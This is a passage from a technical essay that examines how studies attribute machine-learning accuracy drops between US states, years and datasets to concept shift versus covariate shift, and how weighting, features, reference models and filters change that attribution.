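| Income, younger to older (constructed) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

These figures leave out the accident setting with California as the source. For that setting, Liu and colleagues report that covariate shift dominated in 22 of 31 pairs, which is impossible with 13 targets. The 31 also appears in the package documentation from Tsinghua University and Columbia University, which lists only 13 accident states, including California. Without this setting, concept shift dominated in 271 of 319 pairs, or 85 percent.

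The finding is strongest for comparisons between states in the census survey, where concept shift dominated in 255 of 283 pairs (90 percent). In the accident data, the result depends on the source state. Concept shift dominated in all seven pairs with Texas as the source, but in only two of seven with Florida and three of eleven with Minnesota. The source state can matter in the census data too. In the mobility task, concept shift dominated in all 17 pairs with Pennsylvania as the source, but in only 9 of 17 with California.

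In Liu and colleagues' table, covariate shift dominates most accident pairs with Florida or Minnesota as the source. This conflicts with their statement in the main text that, among natural shifts, covariate shift was prominent only in comparisons between years. It also seems to dominate most pairs with California as the source, if the row with the error at least lists the right shift. The pair from California to Oregon, with its concept-shift share of 60 percent, would then be unusual for its setting.

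Comparisons between years had the opposite result, with covariate shift dominating in all four pairs. Four pairs are too few to conclude much, especially as they cover one task in two states, but they are a reason not to assume the result for places also holds for years. Many deployed models face shift over time, because people train them on past records and use them on later ones.

The overall figure of about 85 percent depends heavily on how many pairs each dataset contributes, and 283 of the 319 pairs compare states in the census survey. If the six natural comparisons in the table counted equally, the average would be 67 percent. That is not a better estimate, because equal weights give far too much influence to the comparison between years, which has only four pairs.

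Later versions of the study have not changed this balance much. The July 2024 version, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), still has five datasets, and its abstract limits the claim to their testbed. The August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, compares 45 methods in 90,000 configurations, but its three additional datasets added only three pairs. If its total of 172 is again the number of pairs before the filter, if the older results are unchanged, and if 47 of the older pairs passed, the three new pairs could only move the figure of 87.2 percent to between 82 and 88 percent.

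### How the choice of pairs affects the count

Liu and colleagues compared places and years partly because they expected more concept shift across them than across demographic groups, where relative regret was low. Their other reason was that organizations often train a model on plentiful data from one place or period and use it in another where they have little.

The second reason is good, and makes the count relevant to real use. But because of the first, the count cannot show how common concept shift is in tabular data generally. If the benchmark had consisted of comparisons between demographic groups, the same method might well have attributed much less of the loss to concept shift.

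The filter on the size of the drop removes pairs whose drop is too small for a stable share, but it can also make concept shift look more dominant than it is across all pairs. Suppose covariate shift lowers accuracy by two points in every pair, and the effect of concept shift is spread evenly between a gain of 4 points and a loss of 12. A pair then has a drop of more than eight points only if concept shift accounts for more than six of them. Every pair that passes an eight-point filter therefore has a concept-shift share above 75 percent. But in more than a third of all pairs, concept shift lowers accuracy by less than covariate shift does, or even raises it.

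In this example, concept shift varies more between pairs than covariate shift does, so large drops occur mainly where concept shift is large. If covariate shift varied more, the filter would favor pairs with large covariate shift instead. The published figures don't show which case describes the census data better.

The count measures how often concept shift is the main cause when a model has lost a lot of accuracy. This is useful for investigating a failure, but less useful for predicting how a model will perform in a new state, since most moves between states in the income task lower accuracy by five points or less.

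### The 7,650 pairs of states

Zeng and colleagues removed one of these choices by using every state and Puerto Rico as both source and target, which gives 51 × 50 = 2,550 ordered pairs for each of the three census tasks. They again used DISDE with XGBoost.

They report that the shifts are mainly concept shift and present this finding in a chart for each task. From the 2,550 pairs, they selected the 500 with the largest concept-shift terms and plotted the concept-shift and covariate-shift terms for those. They give no percentage for all 2,550 pairs to compare with the first study's 87.2 percent.

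Choosing pairs by their concept-shift term makes concept shift look dominant even if it is not. Suppose that in a set of 2,550 pairs, each shift lowers accuracy by three points on average, with a standard deviation of three points, and that the two losses are independent and normally distributed. Each shift accounts for half of the average loss over all the pairs. In the 500 pairs with the largest concept-shift terms, concept shift lowers accuracy by 7.2 points on average and covariate shift still lowers it by three, so concept shift would account for 71 percent of the average loss in the plotted pairs. Choosing the 500 pairs with the largest covariate-shift terms would make covariate shift account for 71 percent instead.

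Estimation error adds to the effect. DISDE's terms sum to the measured drop, so overestimating the concept-shift term lowers the estimate for covariate shift by the same amount. Sorting pairs by the estimated concept-shift term favors those where it is overestimated. The problem is worst for small states, whose estimates are the least precise. In the income task, South Dakota has 4,899 records and Montana 5,463, compared with 195,665 for California.

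The conclusion may still be right. The selection was meant to find cases with strong concept shift on which to test features from a language model, and it was sensible for that purpose. The first study also found concept shift dominant in 90 percent of its interstate census pairs with drops over five points, without sorting by the concept-shift term. But the charts add less to that result than a reader might expect from the figure of 7,650. They show that hundreds of pairs in each task have a large concept-shift term. A chart of all 2,550 pairs, sorted by the total drop, would have shown how typical those pairs are.

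In the abstract of the conference version, Zeng and colleagues contrast tabular data with image data, where they say covariate shift is more dominant. All three of their datasets are tabular, so their analysis supports only the claim about tabular data.

### Why the pairs are not independent

Pairs that share a state also share its records. Each state appears in 100 of the 2,550 pairs for a task, 50 times as a source and 50 times as a target, so an unusual state affects all 100 of its pairs. Puerto Rico is an obvious candidate because so few people there earn more than $50,000. It could account for as many as 100 of the 500 income pairs that Zeng and colleagues plotted.

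The two directions of a pair are also closely related. DISDE's formula treats the two input distributions alike, so the shared distribution for California and Puerto Rico is the same whichever is the source. The difference in how income depends on the inputs is also the same, and only the model changes. The reverse pair can still give a different answer, because a model trained on Puerto Rican data makes different mistakes, but it compares the same two places and so is not a new example.

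The three tasks also overlap, because they use the same survey. A 25-year-old who works and earns $20,000 can appear in the income, mobility and public-coverage data. The questionnaire is the same everywhere, so any relevant question it omits is missing from every pair.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let the concept-shift share for source i and target j be

share(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

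where μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the effect of the source, bⱼ is the effect of the target and eᵢⱼ is specific to the pair. If these effects are independent, with variances σ_a², σ_b² and σ_e², the variance of the average over all ordered pairs of n states is

σ_a²/n + σ_b²/n + σ_e²/(n(n − 1)).

The last term shrinks with the number of pairs, but the other two shrink only with the number of states. Suppose each of the three effects has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 51 states, the standard error of the average share is then 2.0 points, whereas treating the 2,550 pairs as independent would give 0.34. The 2,550 pairs are therefore about as informative as 76 independent ones. Adding the other two tasks would not triple this number, because they involve the same states and some of the same people.

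The first study has a form of the same problem, because each of its six natural settings has only one source. All 50 income pairs, for example, use models trained on data from Californians. Its interstate census pairs are also among the later study's 7,650 pairs, so the later study extends the first but does not replicate it on new data.

The dependence between pairs matters less for a claim about these places in this survey than for a claim about tabular data in general. The pairs cover all 50 states and Puerto Rico, so the count is complete for those places, and the main uncertainty comes from the decomposition itself. Support for a general claim depends on how many different populations, surveys and prediction tasks the evidence covers, and the 7,650 pairs come from three tasks in one survey of one country. The first study adds taxi rides in four cities and road accidents in 14 states,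 and in the accident data neither shift clearly dominates.

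## Unrecorded variables as a source of concept shift

People with the same recorded input can have different outcomes in different places. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this happens because the data leave out variables that affect the outcome and vary between places. For income, the missing variables could be economic and political conditions. For disease, they could be lifestyle and socioeconomic status, which medical records may not include.

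### How a missing variable changes the relation

Let C be a variable that affects the label but is not among the inputs. Cases with the same input can have different values of C, so the distribution of their labels is an average over those values:

P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X, c) · P(c|X).

Here P(c|X) is how common the value c is among cases with input X. Suppose that P(Y|X, c) is the same in the source and the target, so that cases alike in both X and C have the same chances everywhere. Then

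Q(Y|X) − P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X, c) · [Q(c|X) − P(c|X)].

A change in P(c|X) alone can therefore produce concept shift. If Y and C each take only the values 0 and 1, the chance of a positive label changes by

[P(Y=1|X, C=1) − P(Y=1|X, C=0)] · [Q(C=1|X) − P(C=1|X)].

The first bracket is how much C matters once X is known, and the second is how much C's frequency changes among cases with the same X. Leaving out C causes concept shift only if both are nonzero. If one state has more smokers only because it has more older men, and the data include age and sex, then leaving out smoking causes no concept shift.

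As an example, take cases that all have the same input. The chance of a positive label is 0.7 when C = 1 and 0.2 when C = 0, in both the source and the target. C = 1 holds for 90 percent of source cases but only 30 percent of target cases. The overall chance of a positive label is then

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65 in the source, and

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35 in the target.

Without C, a model has to make the same prediction for every case, and "positive" is the best one for the source. With C, the best model predicts "positive" when C = 1, which is right 70 percent of the time, and "negative" when C = 0, which is right 80 percent of the time.

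| | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best source model without C | 65% | 35% |
| Best source model with C | 71% | 77% |

The first model, which doesn't have C as an input, loses 30 points of accuracy. Its input is the same for everyone, so the whole loss comes from concept shift. The second model has C as an input, and only the frequency of C has changed, so the only remaining shift is covariate shift. This model gains 6 points because the target has more of the cases that are easier to predict.

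Including C in the decomposition can change the diagnosis even when the model stays the same. The model that always predicts "positive" is wrong for 30 percent of cases with C = 1 and 80 percent of cases with C = 0, in both places. If an analyst includes C, the conditional risks match and DISDE attributes the whole 30-point drop to covariate shift. Without C, it attributes the whole drop to concept shift. Cai and colleagues explicitly allow the decomposition to use columns that the model ignores.

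The type of shift therefore depends on which features are recorded. Liu and colleagues' finding that concept shift dominates in the income task partly reflects the few columns that Ding and colleagues chose for it.

Adding columns can also create concept shift. Suppose half the labels are positive in both the source and the target, and a new column always equals the label in the source and its opposite in the target. Without the column there is no concept shift, but a model that relies on the column falls from 100 percent accuracy in the source to zero in the target.

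### Adding English proficiency to the income task

Liu and colleagues found that the relation between the inputs and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated people in fields such as management and education. They guessed that language might matter in those jobs. Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, but the income task has no column for how well a person speaks English. The census survey records this, so they added it to the inputs and retrained the model.

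| | California | Puerto Rico | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 81.7% | 71.4% | 10.3 points |
| With English proficiency | 81.8% | 79.7% | 2.1 points |

These figures come from the first version of the study (July 2023) and probably explain why the caption in the published version still gives a drop of 10.3. The new column barely changed accuracy in California but raised it by 8.3 points in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues also report that it improved accuracy there for all 22 training methods they compared.

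Adding English proficiency did not significantly help a model trained in California and tested in South Dakota. Accuracy originally fell by 9.9 points in South Dakota, nearly as much as in Puerto Rico, and DISDE attributed 65 percent of the loss to concept shift. English proficiency therefore does not explain the concept shift of about 6 points in South Dakota. A missing variable can matter a lot for one target and hardly at all for another, even with the same source and task.

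The experiment supports the missing-variable explanation, but it provides little evidence about what causes the difference in incomes. Liu and colleagues write only that the missing column "may be one cause" of the shift, and they call the case study a heuristic illustration. They also note that Puerto Rico and California differ in their economies, job markets and cost of living.

The column could have raised accuracy even if English had no effect on pay in Puerto Rico. Only 11 percent of the Puerto Ricans in the income data earn more than $50,000, so almost anything that makes the model predict "below $50,000" more often will raise accuracy there. Californians who speak little English probably earn less on average. A model that learns this will predict "below" for many Puerto Ricans and will usually be right, even if they earn less because wages are lower across the island.

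The low share of high earners also suggests that much concept shift remains. A rule that predicts "below" for everyone would be right about 89 percent of the time in Puerto Rico, 9 points better than the improved model. If no concept shift remained, the best rule for California would also be the best for Puerto Rico, and could not do worse than a constant prediction. Imperfect training may explain part of the gap, since California has few people with records like those of typical Puerto Ricans. But the remaining drop of 2.1 points probably understates how much the two places differ.

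A firmer test would compare the California model with one trained on the same columns of data on Puerto Ricans. Testing other columns that separate the two populations but have no plausible effect on pay would also help. If these columns raised accuracy just as much, the case for language would be weak.

### Rules, prices and measurement

Some causes of concept shift are the same for everyone in a place. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of food stamps, for which US states have different eligibility rules. Identical households can therefore get different answers in different states. Prices and wages can have a similar effect in the income task, because the $50,000 threshold is the same everywhere but pay for the same work varies.

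If such a rule is treated as the missing variable C, adding it as a column would not help a model trained in a single state, because the rule has only one value in that state's data. The model in the worked example could learn what happens when C = 0 because a tenth of the source cases had that value. The modeller needs training data from several states, or enough knowledge of the rule to build it into the inputs, for example by expressing household income as a fraction of the local limit.

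Measurement error also fits the formula, with the true value as C. Suppose the survey records hours worked with some error, and income depends on the true hours. Among people recorded as working 40 hours, the distribution of true hours depends on both the errors and how common each true value is in the population. The relation between recorded hours and income can therefore differ between two places even if the survey is equally inaccurate in both.

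Concept shift can also come from how hospitals produce the labels. If one hospital detects 90 percent of cases of a disease and another detects only 60 percent, identical patients will be diagnosed at different rates. Adding more information about the patients will not remove this difference.

A confounder is a variable that affects both the inputs and the label. Reddy and colleagues note that when the distribution of an unrecorded confounder changes, covariate shift, label shift and concept shift can occur together. This may be one reason the census pairs combine several kinds of shift. For instance, a state's economic policy might affect both household income and who receives food stamps. This example is a hypothesis, which Reddy and colleagues got by asking the language model GPT-4o for possible confounders.

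Their measurements of the shifts are less convincing. They estimate concept shift as the information that the domain gives about the label once the inputs are known. For seven of eight tasks, these estimates are between 1.9 and 2.1, at least eight times their estimates of covariate shift. Concept shift values this high are impossible, because a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information.

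### Do causal features give stable relations?

A missing variable can make a column's relation to the label unstable, so one might try to keep only the columns whose relation is stable. A popular way to do this is to use only the causes of the label. For example, smoking should raise the risk of disease everywhere, while the link between disease and insurance coverage may depend on local rules. In theory, if a model uses all the direct causes of the label, the relation it learns still holds in a new place, provided the shift changes only the inputs and not how they produce the label.

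*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tabular tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Nastl and Hardt sorted each task's columns using published research and, for some tasks, a doctor's advice.

- A *causal* feature almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
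- The *arguably causal* features include all the causal ones, plus those that plausibly affect the label or that may both affect it and be affected by it.
- An *anti-causal* feature is almost certainly an effect of the label, with no plausible effect in the other direction.

In the diabetes task, education and former smoking are causal. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain, so obesity is only arguably causal. High blood pressure is anti-causal.

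| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Public coverage | 19 | 16 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

They trained many kinds of models on each set of columns, chose settings using only data from the training domains, and tested the models in a new domain. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the training domains and the new domain. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the causal set in all 16. In the five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding even these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains.

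The accuracy drop was no smaller with causal features either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with only causal ones. It was clearly smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

Training methods that look for stable relations did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to find causes from data rarely found any, and one listed the number of weeks a person had worked among the causes of unemployment.

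The sorting surely contains some mistakes, but Nastl and Hardt checked whether these could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of columns for each task. Some smaller sets beat the full one only in ASSISTments, where the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of these smaller sets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether the student answers correctly, so this exception is not evidence in favor of causal features.

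The comparison with the strictly causal set is a little unfair to the theory, which requires all the direct causes. Five columns out of 7,491 are unlikely to include every cause of death in a hospital. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the most common label. The arguably causal set is a better test, and it comes much closer to the full set, with accuracy drops that were indistinguishable in 15 tasks. Reddy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the same three sets on tasks from this collection. Their averages for XGBoost were:

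| Features | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in new domains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

Almost all of the gain comes from moving from the causal to the arguably causal set. With three of the other four training methods tested, the arguably causal set did slightly better in new domains than the full set. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using only a few variables known to be causes than for using every column.

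### Why the full set of features wins

Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory, but its assumptions probably fail in data like these. They also offer a simple reason why using every column might work. If each domain is a reweighted version of the others, with every kind of case present in all of them, then the best classifier for one domain is also the best for the rest. The modeller should then build the most accurate classifier possible, and more columns help with that.

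This holds under covariate shift, but it can fail if the weights also depend on unrecorded variables. In the worked example, the target reweights the source and both values of C occur in each, yet the best prediction without C changes from "positive" to "negative". The explanation therefore fits poorly with the finding that concept shift causes most of the loss in census tasks.

Reddy and colleagues offer an explanation that does allow for concept shift. A column that has no effect on the label can still help prediction if it carries information about an unrecorded variable that does. Suppose a column D in the worked example matches C in 90 percent of cases in both places but has no effect on the label, so keeping only causal features would exclude it. The best source model then predicts "positive" when D = 1 and "negative" when D = 0. Its accuracy is 66.8 percent in the source and 71.6 percent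 in the target, compared with 65 and 35 percent without D.

Some concept shift remains. Among cases with D = 0, the chance of a positive label falls from 45 percent in the source to 22 percent in the target. But "negative" is the better prediction in both, so this shift does not reduce the model's accuracy. Reddy and colleagues likewise found, in simulations with a known confounder, that adding such stand-in columns reduced both concept shift and prediction error. Their more general proof assumes that the columns are neither causes nor effects of the label, so it does not cover columns like the one whose relation to the label reverses.

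The size of the shift matters too. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why methods based on stable features often lose to ordinary training. The training data usually cannot reveal which features are stable, and the stable ones may not predict very well. They illustrate the second with a model in which a quantity Y has two causes and two effects:

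Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise.

Each noise term has a variance of 1. In the target, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each shift upward by an amount t, while X₄ depends on Y as before. The squared errors of three models trained on the source are then:

| Features | Squared error in the target |
|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 |
| The two causes and X₄ | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The full model relies partly on X₃, whose relation to Y has changed, so its error grows with t. It still beats the model with only the causes until t reaches about 2.4, and the best stable set until t reaches about 1.2, slightly more than the standard deviation of the noise. If the shifts in typical tabular tasks are small in this sense, we would expect Nastl and Hardt's results. The example also shows that the best stable set can include an effect of the label, so the variables in a stable set are not necessarily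 causes.

*CAFE* (2026) reports better results for a method that uses approximate causal structure to guide the construction of new features. Census models built this way keep 91.4 to 95.2 percent of their original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a competing method that builds features from correlations did worse than a model with the raw columns. This is evidence that carelessly built features can hurt performance, but it does not show that removing non-causal columns helps. The retained performance is also not exceptional. A model that falls from 82 to 77 percent accuracy keeps 94 percent of its original accuracy, and most moves between states in the income task cause no larger a drop.

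Source data alone cannot show whether a shift is large enough to favour the stable features, but a few labelled target cases can. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed to choose reliably between the full model and one that uses only the stable features is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in their target errors. When the shift is large, the full model does much worse than the stable one, so few labelled cases are needed.

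## Choices that change the share given to concept shift

The share of an accuracy drop attributed to concept shift depends on which variables the data record, the population used to compare the two places, the model, the features and the estimation method. Changing any of these can change whether concept shift accounts for more than half of the drop between the same pair of places.

### The comparison population

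In the earlier two-input example, the model's error rate rises by 0.28 between source and target. Its error stays at 0.10 on input a but rises from 0.30 to 0.50 on input b. The concept-shift term therefore depends on how common b is in the population used for the comparison.

| Inputs used for the comparison | Frequency of b | Concept shift | Covariate shift | Concept-shift share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
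| Source | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 14% |
| Shared distribution | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 36% |
| Target | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 57% |

Every row uses the same data and model, but an analyst would conclude only with target inputs that the accuracy loss is mostly concept shift.

The rows differ because the two shifts interact. Covariate shift alone would raise the error rate by 0.12, because b is harder than a even in the source. Concept shift alone would raise it by 0.04, because few source cases are b. The remaining 0.12 arises only because b becomes both more common and harder to predict. In general, the interaction is

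Σ_x [q(x) − p(x)] · [R_Q(x) − R_P(x)].

The interaction term between covariate shift and concept shift is positive when the model's error rises most on inputs that are more common in the target. The data don't determine which shift caused it, just as nothing determines how much of a rectangle's extra area is due to its greater width rather than its greater height.

The split that *Who experiences large model decay and why?* starts from weights concept shift by target inputs:

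E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)] =

(E_Q[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]) *covariate shift*

\+ E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)] *concept shift*

This formula changes the inputs first and the relation second, so the whole interaction counts as concept shift, whereas the reverse order would count it as covariate shift. Swapping source and target while keeping the same model also changes the concept-shift term, from 0.16 to −0.04. DISDE's term would only change sign, from 0.10 to −0.10.

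The best weighting depends on the question. Someone using the model in the target may want to know how many of its errors there come from the changed relation between inputs and labels, which calls for weighting by target inputs. DISDE measures the effect of that change only on inputs common in both source and target, because the source error on some target inputs can be hard to estimate.

### Averaging over the two orders

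Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Here the "players" are the parts of the distribution, P(X) and P(Y|X), and the amount to divide is the change in the model's loss. With only these two parts, the concept-shift term is

½ E_P[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)] + ½ E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)].

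In the two-input example, the Shapley value is (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.10, which matches DISDE's result because the source and target frequencies mirror each other. In general, the Shapley value weights an input by p(x) + q(x), so an input that is common in only the source or only the target still gets a large weight, whereas DISDE gives it little.

A linear example shows how much the methods' results can differ. The setup comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the numbers are invented. X is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 in the source and 2 in the target. Y is X times a slope, plus noise, and the slope falls from 1 in the source to 0.5 in the target. The model has learned the source slope perfectly, so its expected squared error at input x rises by 0.25x², which averages 1.25 over the target inputs.

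| Weighting | Concept-shift term | Concept-shift share |
|---|---|---|
| Source inputs | 0.25 | 20% |
| DISDE's shared distribution | 0.40 | 32% |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 60% |
| Target inputs | 1.25 | 100% |

DISDE attributes 68 percent of this model's accuracy loss to covariate shift, even though the model would have lost no accuracy if only the inputs had changed. In both examples, DISDE gives concept shift a smaller share than target weighting does. It can give a larger share when the relation between inputs and labels changes most for inputs that are more common in the source. The published shares for the census pairs do not show which case is typical, so the choice of weighting could have made concept shift look either more or less dominant.

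To check how much DISDE's results depend on the choice of shared distribution, Cai and colleagues repeated their three census tests with two alternatives. One, based on the smaller of the two densities, min{p(x), q(x)}, gave similar results. The other keeps only inputs whose two densities are within a chosen ratio of each other and weights them by p(x) + q(x). Its results depended on the chosen ratio, so Cai and colleagues do not recommend it. In the linear example, a strict ratio keeps only inputs near x = 1, where the two densities are equal, and gives a share of about 20 percent. As the ratio loosens, the share approaches the Shapley value's 60 percent.

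The check is reassuring, but it did not include weighting by source inputs or by target inputs, which makes a much bigger difference. The first alternative stays close to DISDE's own density, so it should give similar answers. In the linear example, it gives 29 percent instead of 32.

The method of Zhang and colleagues can also divide the inputs into several parts. They made older patients rarer in data from Midwestern hospitals, trained a model on that data to predict deaths in intensive care, and tested it on 250 patients in the South. The model's Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5 percent, to the difference in age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the performance gap by 36.6 percent.

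Dividing the shift into more parts can also change concept shift's share. Suppose the interaction of 0.12 in the two-input example arose only when both age and education had changed. If age and education are treated as separate parts, concept shift comes last in a third of the possible orders, so it gets a third of the interaction instead of half, and its term falls from 0.10 to 0.08.

Even the split into P(X) and P(Y|X) is a choice. Zhang and colleagues prefer to split the distribution by causal direction, so if the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, they use P(Y) and P(X|Y). They give two linear processes, one for each causal direction, in which the same model's loss rises by the same amount. A change in the inputs causes the rise in one process, and a change in how common different labels are causes it in the other. The second change also alters P(Y|X), so DISDE can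 count part of its effect as concept shift. The analyst has to supply the causal direction because data alone generally cannot establish it.

### The reference model

The concept-shift term measures how concept shift affects one model's loss. In the linear example, suppose the model's slope is 0.75 instead of 1, perhaps because a penalty on large coefficients shrank it. This is too low by 0.25 in the source and too high by 0.25 in the target. The expected squared error at each input is therefore the same in both places, so the concept-shift term is zero under every weighting, although the true slope has halved. Covariate shift alone still raises the model's average squared error by 0.25.

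Real models differ in a similar way. Liu and colleagues report the following average accuracies for models trained on data from Mississippi to predict whether a person lived at the same address a year earlier.

| Model | Mississippi | Hawaii | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 80.0% | 71.2% | −8.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 76.9% | 76.9% | 0.0 points |
| Neural network with χ²-DRO | 76.3% | 78.4% | +2.1 points |

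Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize its worst loss over a set of distributions near the source. The symbol χ² refers to the distance measure that defines the set.

The 82 percent concept-shift share for this pair applies only to XGBoost. Logistic regression had no average drop in accuracy to divide, and the DRO model gained accuracy, although all three were compared on the same two populations. The DRO model may have avoided a loss mainly by learning little. Two close variants of it both reached 78.6 percent in Hawaii with almost no variation between runs, as would happen if they predicted "same address" for nearly everyone.

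XGBoost is a sensible reference model because it is accurate and widely used. But it is also flexible, so it can learn detailed patterns that hold only in the source, and it may lose more accuracy to concept shift than a simple model would. Zeng and colleagues measured concept shift with XGBoost and used the results to choose pairs for comparing other kinds of models, but a pair with strong concept shift for XGBoost may not have it for a neural network.

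The concept shift term is also an average, so gains for some people can cancel losses for others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* gives the example of a hospital model whose accuracy falls only from 85 to 83 percent at a second hospital but falls much further for some group of patients. Its method tests whether concept shift raises the loss by more than a chosen tolerance in any subgroup above a chosen size, and runs a separate test for covariate shift. Such a test needs less data than identifying and measuring every affected group. It can detect harm to a subgroup even when the average change is small, but it does not estimate concept shift's share of the loss.

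When the two shifts have opposite effects on accuracy, concept shift's share of the loss can exceed 100 percent or be negative, so the effects are easier to understand in percentage points.

### Features and learned representations

DISDE can compare cases by features φ(X) instead of raw inputs. The domain classifier then uses φ(X), and the concept-shift term measures how the model's loss changes among cases with the same features. This is useful for images, because two photographs almost never have identical pixels.

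Features that discard information can turn covariate shift into concept shift. In the two-input example, if φ gives a and b the same value, the domain classifier cannot distinguish the source from the target, so the entire increase of 0.28 counts as concept shift.

If each value of φ(X) corresponds to exactly one input, the features keep all the information in X, and P(Y|φ(X)) is the same as P(Y|X). This limits what Zeng and colleagues' language-model features can do. They write each census record as text, have a language model turn it into a list of 4,096 numbers, and train a small neural network on those numbers. This may make it easier to learn the target's relation from a few labelled records, but it cannot restore a variable that the survey left out. They also tried adding text about each state's economy. This does add information, but a model trained in a single state cannot learn to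 use it, just as it cannot learn to use a column for a state's rules.

Cai and colleagues' satellite-image experiment shows how much the features can matter. The task is to identify the use of land or buildings in images from FMoW-WILDS, a dataset based on the Functional Map of the World. The source images date from before 2013, while the target images date from 2016 or later and come from a different mix of regions.

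Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks. One used ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss on the source. The other used DANN (Domain-Adversarial Neural Network), which also uses unlabelled target images. DANN is meant to prevent losses from covariate shift by learning features that predict the source labels but make source and target images hard to tell apart. For each network, the domain classifier was a logistic regression on the features from the second-to-last layer.

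The table gives the results in percentage points of accuracy, with standard errors in parentheses. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, P→S | 2.82 (0.15) | 0.25 (0.13) |
| Concept shift | −0.04 (0.40) | 5.29 (0.40) |
| Covariate shift, S→Q | 4.62 (0.15) | 1.49 (0.13) |
| Accuracy drop | 7.40 | 7.03 |
| Concept-shift share | about 0% | 75% |

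As intended, DANN cut the loss attributed to covariate shift, from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the loss attributed to concept shift rose by 5.3 points, so the total drop barely changed, and DANN was no more accurate on the target than ordinary training. Cai and colleagues suggest that making the features indistinguishable may be the wrong goal for these data.

If the features have the same distribution in the source and target, and the labels depend on them in the same way, then each label must be equally common in both. Suppose airports make up 5 percent of the source images and 10 percent of the target images. A network that gives the two sets of features the same distribution must then give some airports the same features as other sites, and the labels for those features will differ between source and target.

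The share of 75 percent describes the features that DANN learned. Both networks used the same images and labels, so the share is not evidence that people had started to label images differently. It may be somewhat too high, because logistic regression could have missed some of the remaining differences between features designed to be hard to tell apart.

### Estimation, filters and cut-offs

A domain classifier can distort the share given to concept shift even if it correctly identifies which inputs are more typical of the target. In the two-input example, if there are equal numbers of source and target records, the correct probability that a record came from the target is 0.2 for input a and 0.8 for input b. The table shows what happens if the classifier's probabilities are too close to 0.5 or too far from it.

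| Domain classifier | π(a) | π(b) | b in weighted source | b in weighted target | Concept-shift share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Not confident enough | 0.35 | 0.65 | 32% | 68% | 75% |
| Too confident | 0.10 | 0.90 | 69% | 31% | −5% |

All three classifiers guess the origin of a record correctly 80 percent of the time, and their average probability is 0.5, as it should be, so neither figure would reveal the problem. It would show up in a calibration curve or in a comparison of how common b is in the two weighted samples.

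Small samples are another problem, and weighting reduces their effective size. A common measure of effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a record's weight. In the earlier version of the example with 1,000 source records and 250 target records, the target records have an effective sample size of only 160. Even with the correct weights, the concept-shift term of 10 points has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 17 points, or from a tenth to three-fifths of the 28-point increase in error. Zhang and colleagues also had 250 target records in their intensive-care study, and they divided the loss among more than two parts. They acknowledge some variance in their weighted estimates.

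The census samples are usually much larger, but Liu and colleagues give their shares without intervals. In Cai and colleagues' test with West Virginia and Maryland, the concept-shift term had a standard error of about one point. With that error and a drop of eight points, an estimated share of 60 percent would have a 95 percent interval from about 35 to 85 percent, even if the drop were known exactly. With a drop of two points, the interval would extend about 100 points either way, but the eight-point filter removes pairs with drops that small.

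*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) estimates covariate-shift and concept-shift terms with confidence intervals, without requiring the analyst to know the causal relationships between variables. Its method can also divide each term among individual variables. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* argues that this further division can require unrealistically large datasets.

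Counting the pairs with a share over 50 percent hides some of this uncertainty. A different weighting or an estimation error could move a pair from just above that cut-off to below it. The count also treats a share of 51 percent the same as one of 100 percent.

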